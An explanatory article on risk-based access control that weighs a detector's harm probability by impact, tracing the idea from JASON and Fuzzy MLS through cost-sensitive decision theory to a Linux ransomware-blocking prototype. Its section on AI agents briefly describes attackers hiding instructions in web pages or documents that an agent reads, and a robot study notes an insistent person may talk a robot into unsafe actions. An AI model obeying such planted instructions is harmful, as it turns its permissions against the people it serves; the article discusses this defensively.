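# Expected-harm access control: weighing a detector's probability by the impact of the action it guards

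## What the rule is and where it came from

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may do what to which object. The object can be a file, a database or the control panel of a power plant. Security engineers call the requester the subject, which can be a person or a program a person started. An expected-harm rule is one way to automate this decision. It multiplies the probability that a requested action is harmful by a number for the damage the action could do in its setting, and blocks the action when the product is too high.

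### Fixed policies and detectors

Most access control uses fixed policies. The oldest kind is the access control list, which *A Survey of Access Control Models*, a 2009 working draft from the US standards agency NIST, traces to the multiuser computers of the 1970s. Each file has a list of users and what each may do with it, and the operating system checks the list on every request. Later models group people into roles, so that all accountants get the same permissions, or decide based on attributes such as job title and location. In one NIST example, an engineer can open the controls of a critical router in New York only with the right division number, the right title and a New York posting.

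These models differ in how much work they give an administrator, but they all rely on fixed constraints. As Bijon, Krishnan and Sandhu observe in *A Framework for Risk-Aware Role Based Access Control*, a fixed constraint gives the same outcome in every situation until somebody edits it. This makes it predictable, but it also means the constraint doesn't account for what a program is doing with its permissions. If the list lets an accountant rewrite the payroll files, in an ordinary system it also lets a malicious program rewrite them once the accountant has opened a malicious attachment.

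A detector is a classifier or a set of rules that takes in a program's behaviour (how fast it writes, which system functions it calls) and outputs a score or a probability that the action is harmful. The score is an estimate, and innocent behaviour can look harmful. NIST's *Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems* (2007) gives the example of a user who mistypes an address and so tries to connect to a machine without authorisation.

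A system that permits or blocks actions based on such a guess can make two kinds of error. It can block a harmless action, which is a wrongful block (a false positive), or permit a harmful one, which is a missed harm (a false negative). For a given detector, blocking at lower scores reduces missed harms but increases wrongful blocks.

The harm from a false alarm depends on whether a person reviews the detector's score before anything is blocked. The NIST bulletin distinguishes intrusion detection systems, which look for signs of trouble, from intrusion prevention systems, which can also try to stop it, and notes that administrators can usually turn prevention on or off for each type of alert. With prevention off, a false alarm takes a few minutes of an analyst's time. The analyst may also know things the detector has no access to, such as that the accounts department changed its backup software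 yesterday or that the folder in question holds nothing anyone would miss. With prevention on, the false alarm stops somebody's work at once, and nobody supplies the missing knowledge. An automatic rule therefore needs some of that knowledge built in, above all what is at stake.

### The rule in one line

Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi (2026), in *Building a Robust Risk-Based Access Control System*, state such a rule for ransomware, the kind of malicious program that encrypts a victim's files and demands payment for the key. With the symbols changed slightly, it reads:

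**Permit the action if it is on the whitelist or if p × I < τ; otherwise block it.**

Here p is the harm probability, the detector's estimate of how likely the action is to be harmful given the evidence. I is the impact weight, a measure of the damage the action would do in its context if it were harmful. Begovic and colleagues use "context" to mean the user, the program, the location of the file and the type of data. τ (tau) is the tolerance, the level at which the system stops permitting actions. The whitelist contains approved combinations of user, program and place, which the system permits whatever the detector's score.

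Suppose a program starts rewriting files rapidly, and the detector estimates a 20% probability of harm. An administrator has set the tolerance at 1, the impact weight of a temporary folder at 2, and that of the payroll archive at 20. (The numbers are invented, and the unit could be thousands of dollars.) In the temporary folder, the product of probability and impact is 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, which is below 1, so the system lets the program continue. In the payroll archive, the same evidence gives 0.2 × 20 = 4, which is above 1, so the system blocks the program.

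A cut-off on the probability p alone cannot separate the two cases, because it blocks both if set at 20% or lower and permits both if set any higher. The expected-harm rule in effect gives each context its own cut-off, τ divided by I, which is 50% for the temporary folder and 5% for the archive. A 5% cut-off will also block a good deal of legitimate work, such as the payroll department's nightly encryption, and the whitelist is meant to allow such jobs.

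### The JASON report

The case for measuring risk in access decisions came out of the US military's trouble with classified documents. In December 2004 JASON, an independent group of scientists that advises the US government, produced a report for the Department of Defense on how the military shares information. The panel found the classification system so rigid that users worked around it. Troops in Iraq left Predator drone video unclassified and protected it with improvised procedures, according to *JASON Panel Calls for "Radical Change" of Classification System* (2004) in Secrecy News, a newsletter of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS had obtained a copy of the report.

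The panel's remedy began by admitting that some secrets will get out. The nation should decide how many secret and top secret documents it can tolerate losing in a year, and what probability of losing a given intelligence source it can accept. None of these limits can be zero, because every operation carries some risk and a zero limit would stop them all. The system should then distribute information until the risk reaches the limit. Designers had been trying to minimise risk, which the panel called "the wrong metric". It said they should maximise the flow of information while keeping risk within the tolerable limit. The expected-harm rule uses its tolerance, τ, in the same way. It permits actions whose expected harm is below τ and doesn't try to reduce the risk further.

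The panel also wanted officials to judge both the transaction and the document. In its example, reported by The Washington Times (2004), showing a cleared person a classified document once on a secure screen ("soft access") is less risky than giving that person a paper copy ("hard access"). A classification label cannot express this difference because it grades only the damage that disclosure would do. In the terms used here, the label provides only an impact weight, while a detector alone provides only a probability.

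However, the JASON report was only a sketch. The panel proposed tokens as a unit of risk, with one token equal to the risk of letting an average person with a Secret clearance see one document on screen for one day, but it gave no general method for calculating the tokens for other kinds of access. Secrecy News noted that the panel also left aside the political and bureaucratic interests that secrecy serves and how those interests would obstruct reform. The report's central argument eventually reached official guidance. According to FAS (2017), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence told agencies that eliminating risk entirely was not an acceptable basis for their classification guides, because that aim leads them to classify too much and share too little.

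### Fuzzy MLS: risk as a product

Cheng, Rohatgi and colleagues (2007), a group at IBM and the Department of Defense, supplied the missing arithmetic in *Fuzzy Multi-Level Security*. They defined quantified risk as the estimated likelihood that an access will lead to damage, multiplied by the estimated size of that damage. The result is the average loss to expect from granting the access, and it is the p × I of the expected-harm rule. They argued that an organisation restricts access because it fears what people may do with the information later, which nobody can know. Refusing everyone would be safe but useless, so every decision under a policy is "at best an educated guess of the future". A fixed policy is a guess that somebody made in advance and then stopped revising. When it turns out badly, people make exceptions outside the system, and no one can add up the risk of those exceptions.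 Cheng and colleagues wanted to make the guess explicit by expressing it as a number.

They applied the idea to multi-level security (MLS), the scheme in which documents have sensitivity levels and people have clearances. Its classic formulation, the Bell–LaPadula model, forbids anyone to read a document above their clearance or outside the subject categories they are cleared for. Cheng and colleagues rewrote this prohibition as a statement about probability. Let P₁ be the probability that a reader gives in to temptation and leaks the document, and P₂ the probability of a leak by a slip of the tongue. The probability that at least one of them happens, if they are independent, is

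P = P₁ + P₂ − P₁P₂

Under Bell–LaPadula, P₁ is 0 if the reader's clearance is high enough and 1 if it is not, and P₂ is 0 or 1 depending on the categories. On this reading, the strict policy assumes that cleared people never leak and uncleared people always do. The first assumption is false because, as the paper notes, most leaks of classified information come from people with high clearances.

"Fuzzy" MLS lets both probabilities take values in between. For P₁ the authors compute a temptation index from the reader's clearance level s and the document's sensitivity level o:

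TI = a^−(s − o) / (m − o)

where a is a constant greater than 1 and m is a level above any that the organisation would leave to a machine. The index rises with the sensitivity of the document and falls with the trustworthiness of the reader. It never reaches zero, because the authors hold that no one is beyond temptation. An S-shaped curve then turns the index into a probability between 0 and 1. The old prohibition survives as a single point on the scale: a request breaks the Bell–LaPadula clearance rule exactly when TI is greater than 1/(m − o). What used to be a wall becomes a place where the risk is getting high, and the system can answer with something milder than refusal, such as closer auditing.

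The authors chose formulas that matched their intuitions, without claiming to have measured any of this, and expected organisations to tune them with experience. Their probability comes from labels on the person and the document, which exist before the request, whereas Begovic and colleagues' ransomware detector gets its probability from monitoring the program as it runs. The detector's probability can therefore change from one moment to the next while the user and file stay the same.

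### Risk-adaptive access control

A related line of work in US defence circles was called risk-adaptable, later risk-adaptive, access control, or RAdAC. The concept paper, *Risk-Adaptable Access Control (RAdAC)*, models the system on the judgement of a commander in the field who passes classified information to people without clearance because the mission will fail otherwise. A RAdAC system estimates the risk of a request in real time from the trustworthiness of the people, the security of their machines and the threat around them, and compares the result with the acceptable level. If the risk is too high, the system checks whether policy allows operational need to outweigh it, and whether this requester's need is great enough. The expected-harm rule has no separate term for need, so the benefit of an action can only be accounted for in the tolerance or the whitelist.

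In *Using the Flask Security Architecture to Facilitate Risk Adaptable Access Controls*, Gregory and Loscocco describe an early prototype they built at the National Security Agency. The JASON panel had complained that the classification system offered no way to trade security against operational need. The prototype provided one through an on-screen "risk knob". Turning it changed the policy across a small network, and the document server then rechecked every open document and withdrew those that the new policy did not allow. The prototype ran on SELinux, a version of Linux in which a central policy overrides the wishes of individual users. It showed that a system could enforce a changing policy, even on documents already open, but whoever turned the knob still had to estimate the risk.

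In 2009, NIST called implementing RAdAC "daunting". The model needed data from many systems that had no common format, trustworthy information about users and machines, and better machine learning than existed then. Engineering also could not settle who would be accountable for a breach when software made the decision. The concept paper had put full implementation in "2016 and beyond" and predicted resistance from officials appalled at showing secrets to uncleared people.

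Some later designs were more cautious. *An Attribute Based Framework for Risk-Adaptive Access Control Models*, by Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati, gives a sample policy in which a request must stay within a risk limit and also satisfy the usual conditions on clearance and alert level. Under that policy a risk score can only take permissions away, whereas in the original vision it could also grant them.

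### Why adoption stayed limited, and the case of AI agents

*RATION* (Du, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company Perplexity and two American universities, reviews this history and finds that most of it was never put into practice. It suggests that perhaps the conventional methods were good enough. Lists and roles give people permissions that are often broad enough to do serious damage. This works tolerably well because most users act in good faith, audits and the threat of punishment deter many of the rest, and a person can take only so many actions in an hour.

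An AI agent, a language model that carries out tasks by operating software tools, undermines each of those conditions. It acts at machine speed, and punishment does not deter it. It may also do things that its permissions allow but that a human user would rarely think of doing, sometimes because an attacker has hidden instructions in a web page or document that it reads. Du and colleagues therefore conclude that access control for agents should measure risk and keep a running total of it. Their system does this by counting things such as tool calls. It has the same origins as the expected-harm rule, but it does not multiply a probability by a damage figure.

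Their account of the past is hard to test and somewhat at odds with NIST's. Agents create a need for risk-based control, but that need alone won't make it spread if the obstacle was that nobody could get the data or trust the estimates, rather than that nobody needed it. Agents do make the data easier to get, because each of their tool calls can pass through a single checkpoint that records it and can refuse it. No such checkpoint existed for an officer with a paper copy. But agents don't make future damage easier to estimate, since a tool call shows it no more directly than an officer's request did.

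The point about deterrence seems to be the strongest part of the argument. Cheng and colleagues had planned to restrain risky access partly by charging each user for the risk they took and weighing that risk against their results in performance reviews. An agent has no salary or career to protect, so more of the restraint has to come from the decision to permit or block.

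## How the rule follows from minimising expected loss

In the payroll example the administrator set the tolerance τ at 1 without giving a reason. Begovic and colleagues call τ "deployment-defined", meaning that whoever installs the system chooses it. A short calculation shows what τ should be. It also shows that, if I is simply the damage, comparing p × I with τ is exactly right for deciding when to ask somebody but only roughly right for deciding when to block.

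### The cut-off for blocking

Let H be the damage of a missed harm and B the cost of a wrongful block. Suppose for now that correct decisions cost nothing. The system knows only the probability p, so it has to compare expected losses:

- permitting loses p × H
- blocking loses (1 − p) × B

Blocking is better when p × H > (1 − p) × B. Collecting the terms in p on one side gives

p × (H + B) > B

and dividing by H + B gives the cut-off:

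p = B / (B + H)

If a missed harm costs 99 times as much as a wrongful block, the system should block at a probability of 1%.

The inequality p × (H + B) > B has the form of the expected-harm rule, with impact weight I = H + B and tolerance τ = B. The tolerance is the loss from a wrongful block. The impact weight is the damage H plus that loss, because a rise in p raises the expected loss from permitting by H per unit of probability and lowers the expected loss from blocking by B.

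This match holds only if B is the same in every context, since the rule has a single τ. Suppose a wrongful block causes a loss of 10 on an office laptop and 500 on the server that takes customers' orders, and a missed harm causes a loss of 1000 on either. The correct cut-offs are 10/1010, or about 1%, for the laptop and 500/1500, or 33%, for the server. A system that keeps τ at 10 for both machines blocks on the server when p exceeds 10/1500, or 0.67%, which is a fiftieth of the correct cut-off. An administrator can fix this by dividing the inequality by B, which gives p × (1 + H/B) > 1. One tolerance then works everywhere, but the impact weight becomes a ratio of two losses and no longer measures damage alone.

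### Where the simple version fails

A natural reading of "impact weight" is the damage itself, so that I = H. With τ = B the cut-off becomes B/H in place of B/(B + H). Here are both versions for B = 10:

| Damage H | Exact cut-off, 10/(10 + H) | Simple cut-off, 10/H |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 0.99% | 1% |
| 100 | 9.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 50% | 100% |
| 5 | 66.7% | 200% |

The simple version is always too lenient, because its threshold for blocking is too high by a factor of 1 + B/H. This has little effect when the damage is large compared with the loss from a block. At H = 1000, the two versions give different decisions only for actions with a probability between 0.99% and 1%, and the wrong choice there adds at most 0.1 to the expected loss. At H = 100, it adds at most 1.

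At H = 10 the simple version blocks only when the detector's probability is 100%, and at H = 5 it never blocks, because the probability would have to reach 200%. For an action with H = 5 and p = 0.9, the product is 4.5, which is below 10, so the simple version permits it. But permitting it loses 4.5 on average, while blocking it loses 0.1 × 10 = 1. This error occurs when harms are small but nearly certain, so an administrator who tests the rule only on valuable files won't notice it.

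### Elkan's theory of unequal costs

The cut-off is a standard result in machine learning, usually cited to Elkan's *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (2001). Elkan assigns a cost to each of the four combinations of decision and truth, then chooses the decision with the lowest expected cost. It can therefore be right to treat an action as harmful even when it is probably harmless. In his example, a bank may rationally refuse a large card payment that is most likely legitimate.

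Correct decisions can also have losses in this table. The formula B/(B + H) still holds if B and H are differences: B is the loss from blocking a harmless action minus the loss from permitting it, and H is the loss from permitting a harmful action minus the loss from blocking it. Elkan requires both differences to be positive and calls these the "reasonableness" conditions. If only the condition on H fails, because blocking a harmful action causes a greater loss than permitting it, the best policy is to permit everything. He also points out that the four losses have only one degree of freedom for the decision, which here is the ratio of H to B. An organisation that cannot put a number on either error can therefore still use the rule if it can say how many wrongful blocks it would accept to prevent one missed harm.

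Reading H as a difference matters in security because a block often comes late. *Cost Models*, part of a study of intrusion detection from 2000, adds a fraction of the damage to the cost of a correctly detected attack, for what the attacker did before the response. If ransomware would do 1000 of damage and has done 400 of it when the system reacts, blocking prevents only 600, so H is 600. With B = 10, the cut-off rises from 0.99% to 10/610, or 1.6%. The same study also counts the cost of responding, and its system only logs an attack when responding would cost more than the damage.

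Elkan's card example shows how easily B varies. Approving a fraudulent payment of x dollars loses x, and approving a legitimate one earns 2% of x. Refusing a legitimate payment costs $20 because it annoys the customer. Refusing a fraudulent one is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. So H is x + 20 and B is 0.02x + 20, and the cut-offs work out as follows:

| Payment | H | B | Exact cut-off | Cut-off with τ fixed at 22 |
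|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 120 | 22 | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| $1,000 | 1,020 | 40 | 3.8% | 2.1% |
| $10,000 | 10,020 | 220 | 2.1% | 0.2% |

A bank that tuned its tolerance on $100 payments would start refusing $10,000 payments at a probability one-tenth of the exact cut-off. The exact cut-off never falls below about 2%, however large the payment, because the bank's commission grows with its exposure. The same could happen on a computer network if the most valuable data is also the data people most need to work on.

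Elkan warns against measuring costs from different baselines. A well-known German data set on bank loans assigns a cost of 5 to lending to a customer who defaults and 1 to refusing one who would have repaid. He calls this table incoherent because a refusal leaves the bank with the same money whoever the customer was. Ling and Sheng (2008), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning and the Class Imbalance Problem*, note that adding a constant to the costs of both decisions for one kind of case never changes which decision is best. Under both the German table and a corrected one, the bank should therefore refuse when the probability of default exceeds one in six. The inconsistency causes an error when someone adds up the losses from many decisions and treats the total as money.

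### Asking a reviewer

So far the system has had to permit or block. Suppose it can also hold an action and ask a reviewer, who may be a person or a slower and more reliable program. This is escalation. It costs c, which covers the reviewer's time and the delay. If the reviewer is always right, the losses are:

| Choice | Action is harmful | Action is harmless | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permit | H | 0 | p × H |
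| Escalate | c | c | c |
| Block | 0 | B | (1 − p) × B |

Escalating is at least as good as permitting exactly when p × H is at least c, which is the simple product rule with I = H and τ = c. The rule is exact for escalating but only approximate for blocking, because a review adds the same loss whether or not the action is harmful, whereas a block adds a loss only if the action is harmless.

Escalating is better than blocking when (1 − p) × B > c, which means that p is below 1 − c/B. Together the two comparisons divide the scale of probabilities into three zones. With c = 2, B = 10 and H = 1000:

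- below 0.2% the system should permit
- from 0.2% to 80% it should escalate
- above 80% it should block

At p = 5%, for example, permitting loses 50 on average, blocking 9.5 and escalating 2. Having a reviewer lets the system block on its own only when harm is likely. Without one, it would block every action with p above 0.99%, including many that are almost certainly harmless.

With a perfect reviewer available, the impact weight H affects when to ask but not when to block, because the limit for blocking, 1 − c/B, doesn't contain H. If damage falls from 1000 to 100, 10 and 5, the limit for asking rises from 0.2% to 2%, 20% and 40%, but the limit for blocking stays at 80%. The middle zone exists only when the loss from a review, c, is below BH/(B + H), which is 9.9 for H = 1000 and 3.3 for H = 5.

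An administrator who sets τ to the cost of a review, but blocks at that level instead of asking for one, can lose more than by permitting the action or asking. At p = 0.5% and H = 1000, the product is 5, which is above the tolerance of 2, so the system blocks the action and loses 9.95 on average. Permitting it would have lost 5 on average, and asking for a review would have lost 2.

The simple version is also right for blocking in one case, when declining to act causes the same loss whether or not the action would have done harm. Blocking is then better when p × H exceeds that fixed loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this assumption in its model of AI agents that rely on stored information. The assumption fits an organisation where each block creates a support ticket that somebody has to close. It fits less well if most of the loss is interrupted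 work, since stopping ransomware interrupts nobody's work.

### Chow's reject option and its relatives

The three zones predate risk-based access control. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970) describes the best rule for a pattern recogniser that can decline to classify an item. Chow called this rejecting the item, so "reject" in this literature means escalate, not block. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues, 2020) gives the rule for two classes. Every error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of c, which must be less than 0.5. The classifier outputs "positive" when the probability of the positive class is above 1 − c, outputs "negative" when it is below c, and rejects in between. Setting H = B = 1 in the calculation above gives the same limits.

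They also show that the rule amounts to two cost-sensitive decisions, one with its cut-off at c and the other at 1 − c. The detector only has to place the probability on the correct side of each cut-off. With c = 0.2, confusing 88% with 96% does no harm, because both lead to the same decision. With the unequal costs used here, the detector must be accurate around 0.2% and around 80%. Accuracy around 0.2% is likely to be harder to achieve, because the detector must distinguish a 1-in-500 chance that an action is harmful from a 1-in-1,000 chance.

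Doctors use the same scheme. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, advise withholding treatment when disease is improbable, treating without further tests when it is very probable, and testing in between. A later paper, *The threshold model revisited*, distinguishes cases where the probability of disease and the value of the outcomes are independent from cases where they are not. Probability and impact can also be dependent in access control. A program that rewrites files very fast is more likely to be ransomware, and will also destroy more before anyone stops it. An impact weight based only on the user, program and place leaves out this extra damage.

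*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) applies the idea to robots that receive instructions through a language model. It uses Yao's three-way decision theory, a general form of the calculation that allows a different cost for each combination of choice and truth. Entering the costs above (2, 10 and 1000) into Yao's formulas gives 0.2% and 80% again. Derner's own table assigns a cost of 20 to carrying out an unsafe instruction, 4 to refusing a clear one and 1 to asking about a clear one. Asking about an unsafe instruction has a cost of 2, because a person who insists may persuade the robot to carry it out. If an instruction can only be clear or unsafe, the robot should act when the probability that it is unsafe is below 1/19 (about 5%) and refuse when that probability is above 60%.

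Derner tested the method on text instructions with three small language models, and the method carried out none of the 142 unsafe instructions. On household instructions its average loss was 0.28 per instruction, against 0.57 to 0.83 for the alternatives, which included a prompt that listed the loss for each error. The test favours Derner's method because it scored every method by the table of losses that Derner's method is built to minimise. But the prompted model also had those losses and still did worse, so it seems better to calculate the limits outside the model than to have the model weigh the losses itself. The advantage shrank in new settings, where the method's loss was significantly lower in 9 of 18 comparisons and significantly higher in none. The method also needed eleven model outputs per decision, while the alternatives needed one.

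### When the reviewer can be wrong

The assumption of a perfect reviewer affects the limit for blocking far more than the limit for asking. Suppose the reviewer is wrong 5% of the time, about harmful and harmless actions alike. Escalating now loses c plus 5% of whatever the wrong verdict costs:

c + 0.05 × p × H + 0.05 × (1 − p) × B

With c = 2, B = 10 and H = 1000, the limit for asking rises only slightly, from 0.2% to 0.26%, while the limit for blocking falls from 80% to 12.6%. At p = 50%, the reviewer would wrongly approve one harmful action in 20, which alone adds 25 to the expected loss, whereas blocking outright has an expected loss of only 5. The limit for blocking now depends on the impact weight too, and is 52% at H = 100.

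Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this. For a fixed probability of error, they show that as the stakes rise, the best choice moves from acting, to checking first, to declining without a check, under suitable conditions on the check's reliability and the loss it adds. Their example is a delivery address that an agent stored sixty days ago with a recorded confidence of 0.72. The agent can use the address unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before sending something valuable. If the check is fallible, the agent should decline without checking once the potential damage passes a certain level, because even a positive answer could not justify going ahead. No such level exists if the check is perfect and adds a small enough loss.

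Reviewers can also fail to give a useful answer. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) models a person whose answers are right 80% of the time, uninformative 15% and wrong 5%. If the penalty for asking a question is 3, the robot should ask when its confidence in its own diagnosis is below 59%. This threshold is 82% for a penalty of 1 and 24% for a penalty of 6. At a penalty of 10, the robot should never ask.

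The loss from asking, c, may not be constant either. In *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026), an agent that submits a question may have to wait until a person is free, and each period of waiting adds to the loss. Escalating many actions at once therefore increases the loss from each escalation. In the running example at p = 5%, review is clearly the better choice when c = 2, but if a queue pushes c above 9.5, blocking has the lower expected loss.

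### Molloy and colleagues' experiment

Molloy, Dickens and colleagues (2011), in *Risk-Based Access Control Decisions under Uncertainty*, applied the three-way choice to access control and tested it on a company's permissions. A conference version appeared as *Risk-based security decisions under uncertainty* (2012). In their setting, a central server holds the full policy and local machines have to send it every request, which is slow, and impossible when the connection fails. They gave the local machine a classifier, trained on the server's past decisions, that predicts the server's decision on a new request. The machine can act on the prediction or defer to the server. A "harmful" request here is one that the server would refuse, whatever the user's intentions.

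They counted gains as well as losses. Allowing a valid request earns g, and allowing an invalid one does damage dA. Denying a valid request does damage dD, and denying an invalid one changes nothing. Contacting the server costs c, and the server is always right. With p as the probability that the request is invalid, the expected utilities are:

- allow: (1 − p) × g − p × dA
- deny: −(1 − p) × dD
- defer: (1 − p) × g − c

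The gain from valid requests appears in both "allow" and "defer", so it cancels when the machine compares them. Deferring is better than allowing exactly when p × dA exceeds c, which is the product rule for asking again. Deferring is better than denying when (1 − p) × (g + dD) exceeds c. The loss from a wrongful block is therefore the lost gain plus any further damage, or B = g + dD.

Molloy and colleagues describe three attitudes to risk. The neutral one picks the option with the highest expected utility. The cautious one uses a "risk-adjusted" utility, based on a pessimistic estimate of the classifier's reliability. The third ranks options by ordinary expected utility but excludes any whose pessimistic expected damage is above a set limit.

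The pessimistic estimate of a classifier's error rate depends on how much evidence the machine has. The machine represents its uncertainty about the classifier's reliability as a beta distribution, a curve over the possible values of a probability, and averages over, say, the worst 5% of that curve. (The formula in the paper's appendix omits the division by 5% needed for an average, so the description in words is the one to follow.) If a classifier has made nine correct guesses and one wrong one, the plain estimate of its error rate is 10%, but the pessimistic estimate is 35%. With 90 correct and 10 wrong, the plain estimate is still 10% and the pessimistic one is about 17%. If allowing an invalid request does four times as much harm as making a query, the machine should ask when its estimate is above 25%. The cautious machine, which uses the pessimistic estimate, therefore asks in the first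 case and allows the request in the second, while the neutral machine, which uses the plain estimate, allows it in both.

The experiment tested only the risk-adjusted version. The policy came from a corporation's system for granting administrators access, with 881 permissions, 852 users and 6,691 allowed pairs of user and permission. The researchers had no log of real requests, so they generated requests at random and chose the share that were valid. They trained one classifier for each permission, starting in the main runs with ten users who had the permission and ten who did not. They compared the system with a machine that always asks and with caches of earlier answers.

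They assumed the costs for three scenarios. The limits in the last two columns follow from the formulas above for a neutral machine. The cautious machine they tested would ask more often.

| Scenario | g | dA | dD | Allow below | Deny above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military | 2c | 4c | 4c | 25% | 83% |
| Financial | 4c | 40c | 0 | 2.5% | 75% |
| Service provider | 10c | 2c | 100c | 50% | 99% |

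The best-known result, up to 75% fewer queries to the central server, comes from the military scenario, where utility also almost doubled. That scenario assumes that the loss from wrongly allowing a request is only four times the loss from a query, which is mild for secret documents. Even a neutral machine can therefore accept a 25% chance of error. The paper is also unclear about what the 75% is measured against. In the introduction the baseline is a cache, but the results section attributes the reduction to both the caches and the classifiers. In the service-provider scenario, the gain in utility was not statistically significant.

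In other runs, the classifiers achieved up to eight times the cache's utility when most requests were new to the cache. When the cache had usually seen the request before, the two performed almost identically. A version that accepted every guess without weighing the risk of error lost a great deal of utility through a few wrong approvals. The researchers also tested a query penalty of five times the gain from a valid request, as might apply over a satellite link, so asking about a valid request lost more utility than the request provided. The system then sent 65% fewer queries but still ended with negative utility, while the caches lost more than three times as much.

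The experiment supports asking selectively, at least where a central authority has the right answer. It is less informative about detecting malicious behaviour, since no server holds a list of which programs are ransomware.

### What the derivation assumes

The calculation assumes that the system knows H, B and c. Ling and Sheng say that work on cost-sensitive learning usually takes the costs as given, but Elkan's reply to *How to deal with the case when one class is rare?* (2001) cites work with Zadrozny on domains where the costs differ from case to case and have to be estimated along with the probabilities. The calculation also assumes that p is accurate, and *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule stops being optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that the probabilities cannot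 be known exactly in practice, and proposes limiting how often the system may abstain.

Minimising expected loss also means being neutral about risk. The rule treats a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a million dollars as equal to a sure loss of a thousand dollars, although the larger loss might close the company.

Finally, the derivation assumes that permitting one action does not affect the probability or damage of the next. An attacker who knows the tolerance can divide the damage among many small actions, each with a product of probability and damage below τ.

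## A working example: controlling file encryption on Linux

The calculation in the previous section assumes that the harm probability and the losses are known, but a working system has to get them from a running machine. The prototype that Begovic and colleagues described in January 2026 tries to do this for ransomware on Linux. Linux has a permission for writing to a file but none for encrypting it, so a program allowed to edit a document can also encrypt it. The prototype tries to recognise encryption as it begins, then revokes the program's write permission.

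The attacker in this scenario can run any program with an ordinary user's rights, for example because the user opened a malicious download, but does not control the operating system. An attacker who did could turn the defence off.

### Recognising encryption

The detector monitors the kernel, the core of the operating system, which reads and writes files for every other program. Linux includes a tracing tool, ftrace, that can record each kernel function as it starts and finishes. A program that encrypts many files causes a different pattern of kernel function calls from one that only copies them. Begovic, Al-Ali and Malluhi (2025) point out in *Exploiting ftrace's function_graph Tracer Features for Machine Learning* that a more obvious method, looking for random-seeming data in the files, causes many false alarms because compressed files look much like encrypted ones.

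To train the detector, the researchers traced ordinary programs, encryption tools such as OpenSSL and GnuPG, and their own implementations of 13 encryption algorithms. At most a few of the examples came from real ransomware. Each example had the label "encrypted" or "non-encrypted".

Begovic and colleagues kept 36 of 113 candidate measurements. Seven are resource counters, such as memory use and bytes written. Another 27 count how often particular kernel functions run. The last two describe the shape of the network of function calls, such as how often one function forms a bridge between others.

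Two detectors use these measurements. The first is a gradient-boosted model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. It outputs P_enc, the probability that the program is encrypting. The second, called the rule layer, is a single shallow decision tree, a short series of yes/no tests that an administrator can read. It is faster than the first.

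The rule layer began with only two measurements: the memory a program occupied and how often the kernel removed file locks. In simulations with a cut-off of 0.80, it gave four kinds of slow or sparse encryption scores between 0.58 and 0.71, and so missed all of them. It also gave a harmless burst of disk activity 0.82 and blocked it. A new tree that could choose from all 36 measurements scored the encryption at 0.84 to 0.91 and two harmless bursts at 0.05 and 0.09. (With the reported depth limit of two, such a tree has room for at most three tests, so it can't use most of what it is offered.)

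The choice of cut-off makes part of this improvement look larger than it is. With the 0.50 cut-off that the prototype uses for its model, the old tree would have caught all four kinds of slow encryption, but it would also have blocked both harmless bursts, one of which scored 0.79. The new tree's real advantage is the wide gap between its scores for slow encryption and its scores for harmless bursts.

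### From a score to a refusal

In the paper's version of the expected-harm rule, P_enc takes the place of p, so the product to compare with τ is:

R = P_enc × I(user, program, path, file type)

When the rule calls for a block, the system refuses to let the program write.

In this example, SELinux denies access. Every process and file has a label, and Red Hat's *Using SELinux* explains that the policy blocks any interaction between them unless a rule allows it. Some of these rules depend on Booleans, which the Gentoo Wiki describes as settings that an administrator can only turn on or off.

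The prototype puts the programs it controls in one SELinux domain, a label for processes, called encryption_t. These programs may write to users' files only while two switches are both off. The rule layer controls one switch and the model controls the other, so either detector can block writing by turning its switch on. A blocked program can still run and read files.

### The tests

The researchers ran each test three times on a workstation with 64 GB of memory. Its kernel was version 6.14, while the training data only went up to 6.2, so the detectors were monitoring a system somewhat different from those they were trained on.

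For harmless activity they used seven ordinary programs, including a file search, an archiver, a backup tool and a compiler. The model gave these programs scores of 0.02 to 0.08. For harmful activity they ran live samples from three families of Linux ransomware, whose names they withheld. The model scored these at 0.98 or 0.99, and both detectors blocked all three. The main results were:

| Detector | Wrongful blocks | Median time to a block | Data written before the block | F1 |
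|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule layer | 0.5–1% | 16 ms | 10–12 KB | 0.95 |
| Model | 1–2% | 28 ms | 16–20 KB | 0.97 |
| Either one | | 17 ms | | 0.98 |

The time runs from a program's first attempt to write until the switch takes effect. F1 is a score between 0 and 1 that is high only if the detector catches most encryption and most of its alarms are correct. Blocking when either detector fires gave the best F1 and was almost as fast as the rule layer. It must also wrongly block at least as many actions as the model alone, and up to 3% if the two detectors never err on the same action.

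Three families are too few to estimate how often the system would miss ransomware. A detector that missed a quarter of all families would still catch all three about 42% of the time. The samples also behaved in the way that is easiest to detect, working through the folders quickly with many small writes.

Slower ransomware could do more damage before it was blocked. In one simulation, a program encrypted 4 KB at a time and paused for 16 milliseconds after each piece, and the improved rule layer took 1.6 seconds to block it. By then the program could have written up to 400 KB. With 16 KB pieces and pauses of 32 milliseconds, blocking took 2.4 seconds, enough time to write about 1.2 MB. These are small losses on a disk full of documents, but they are 40 to 100 times what the live samples wrote.

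The prototype also cannot recover data the program has already encrypted. *Intermittent File Encryption in Ransomware* (2025) says that defences that monitor behaviour often react only after some data is lost. The paper describes an older system, ShieldFS, which keeps copies of files as programs change them. Such copies would also reduce the harm when a block comes late, whereas turning off write permission only prevents further damage.

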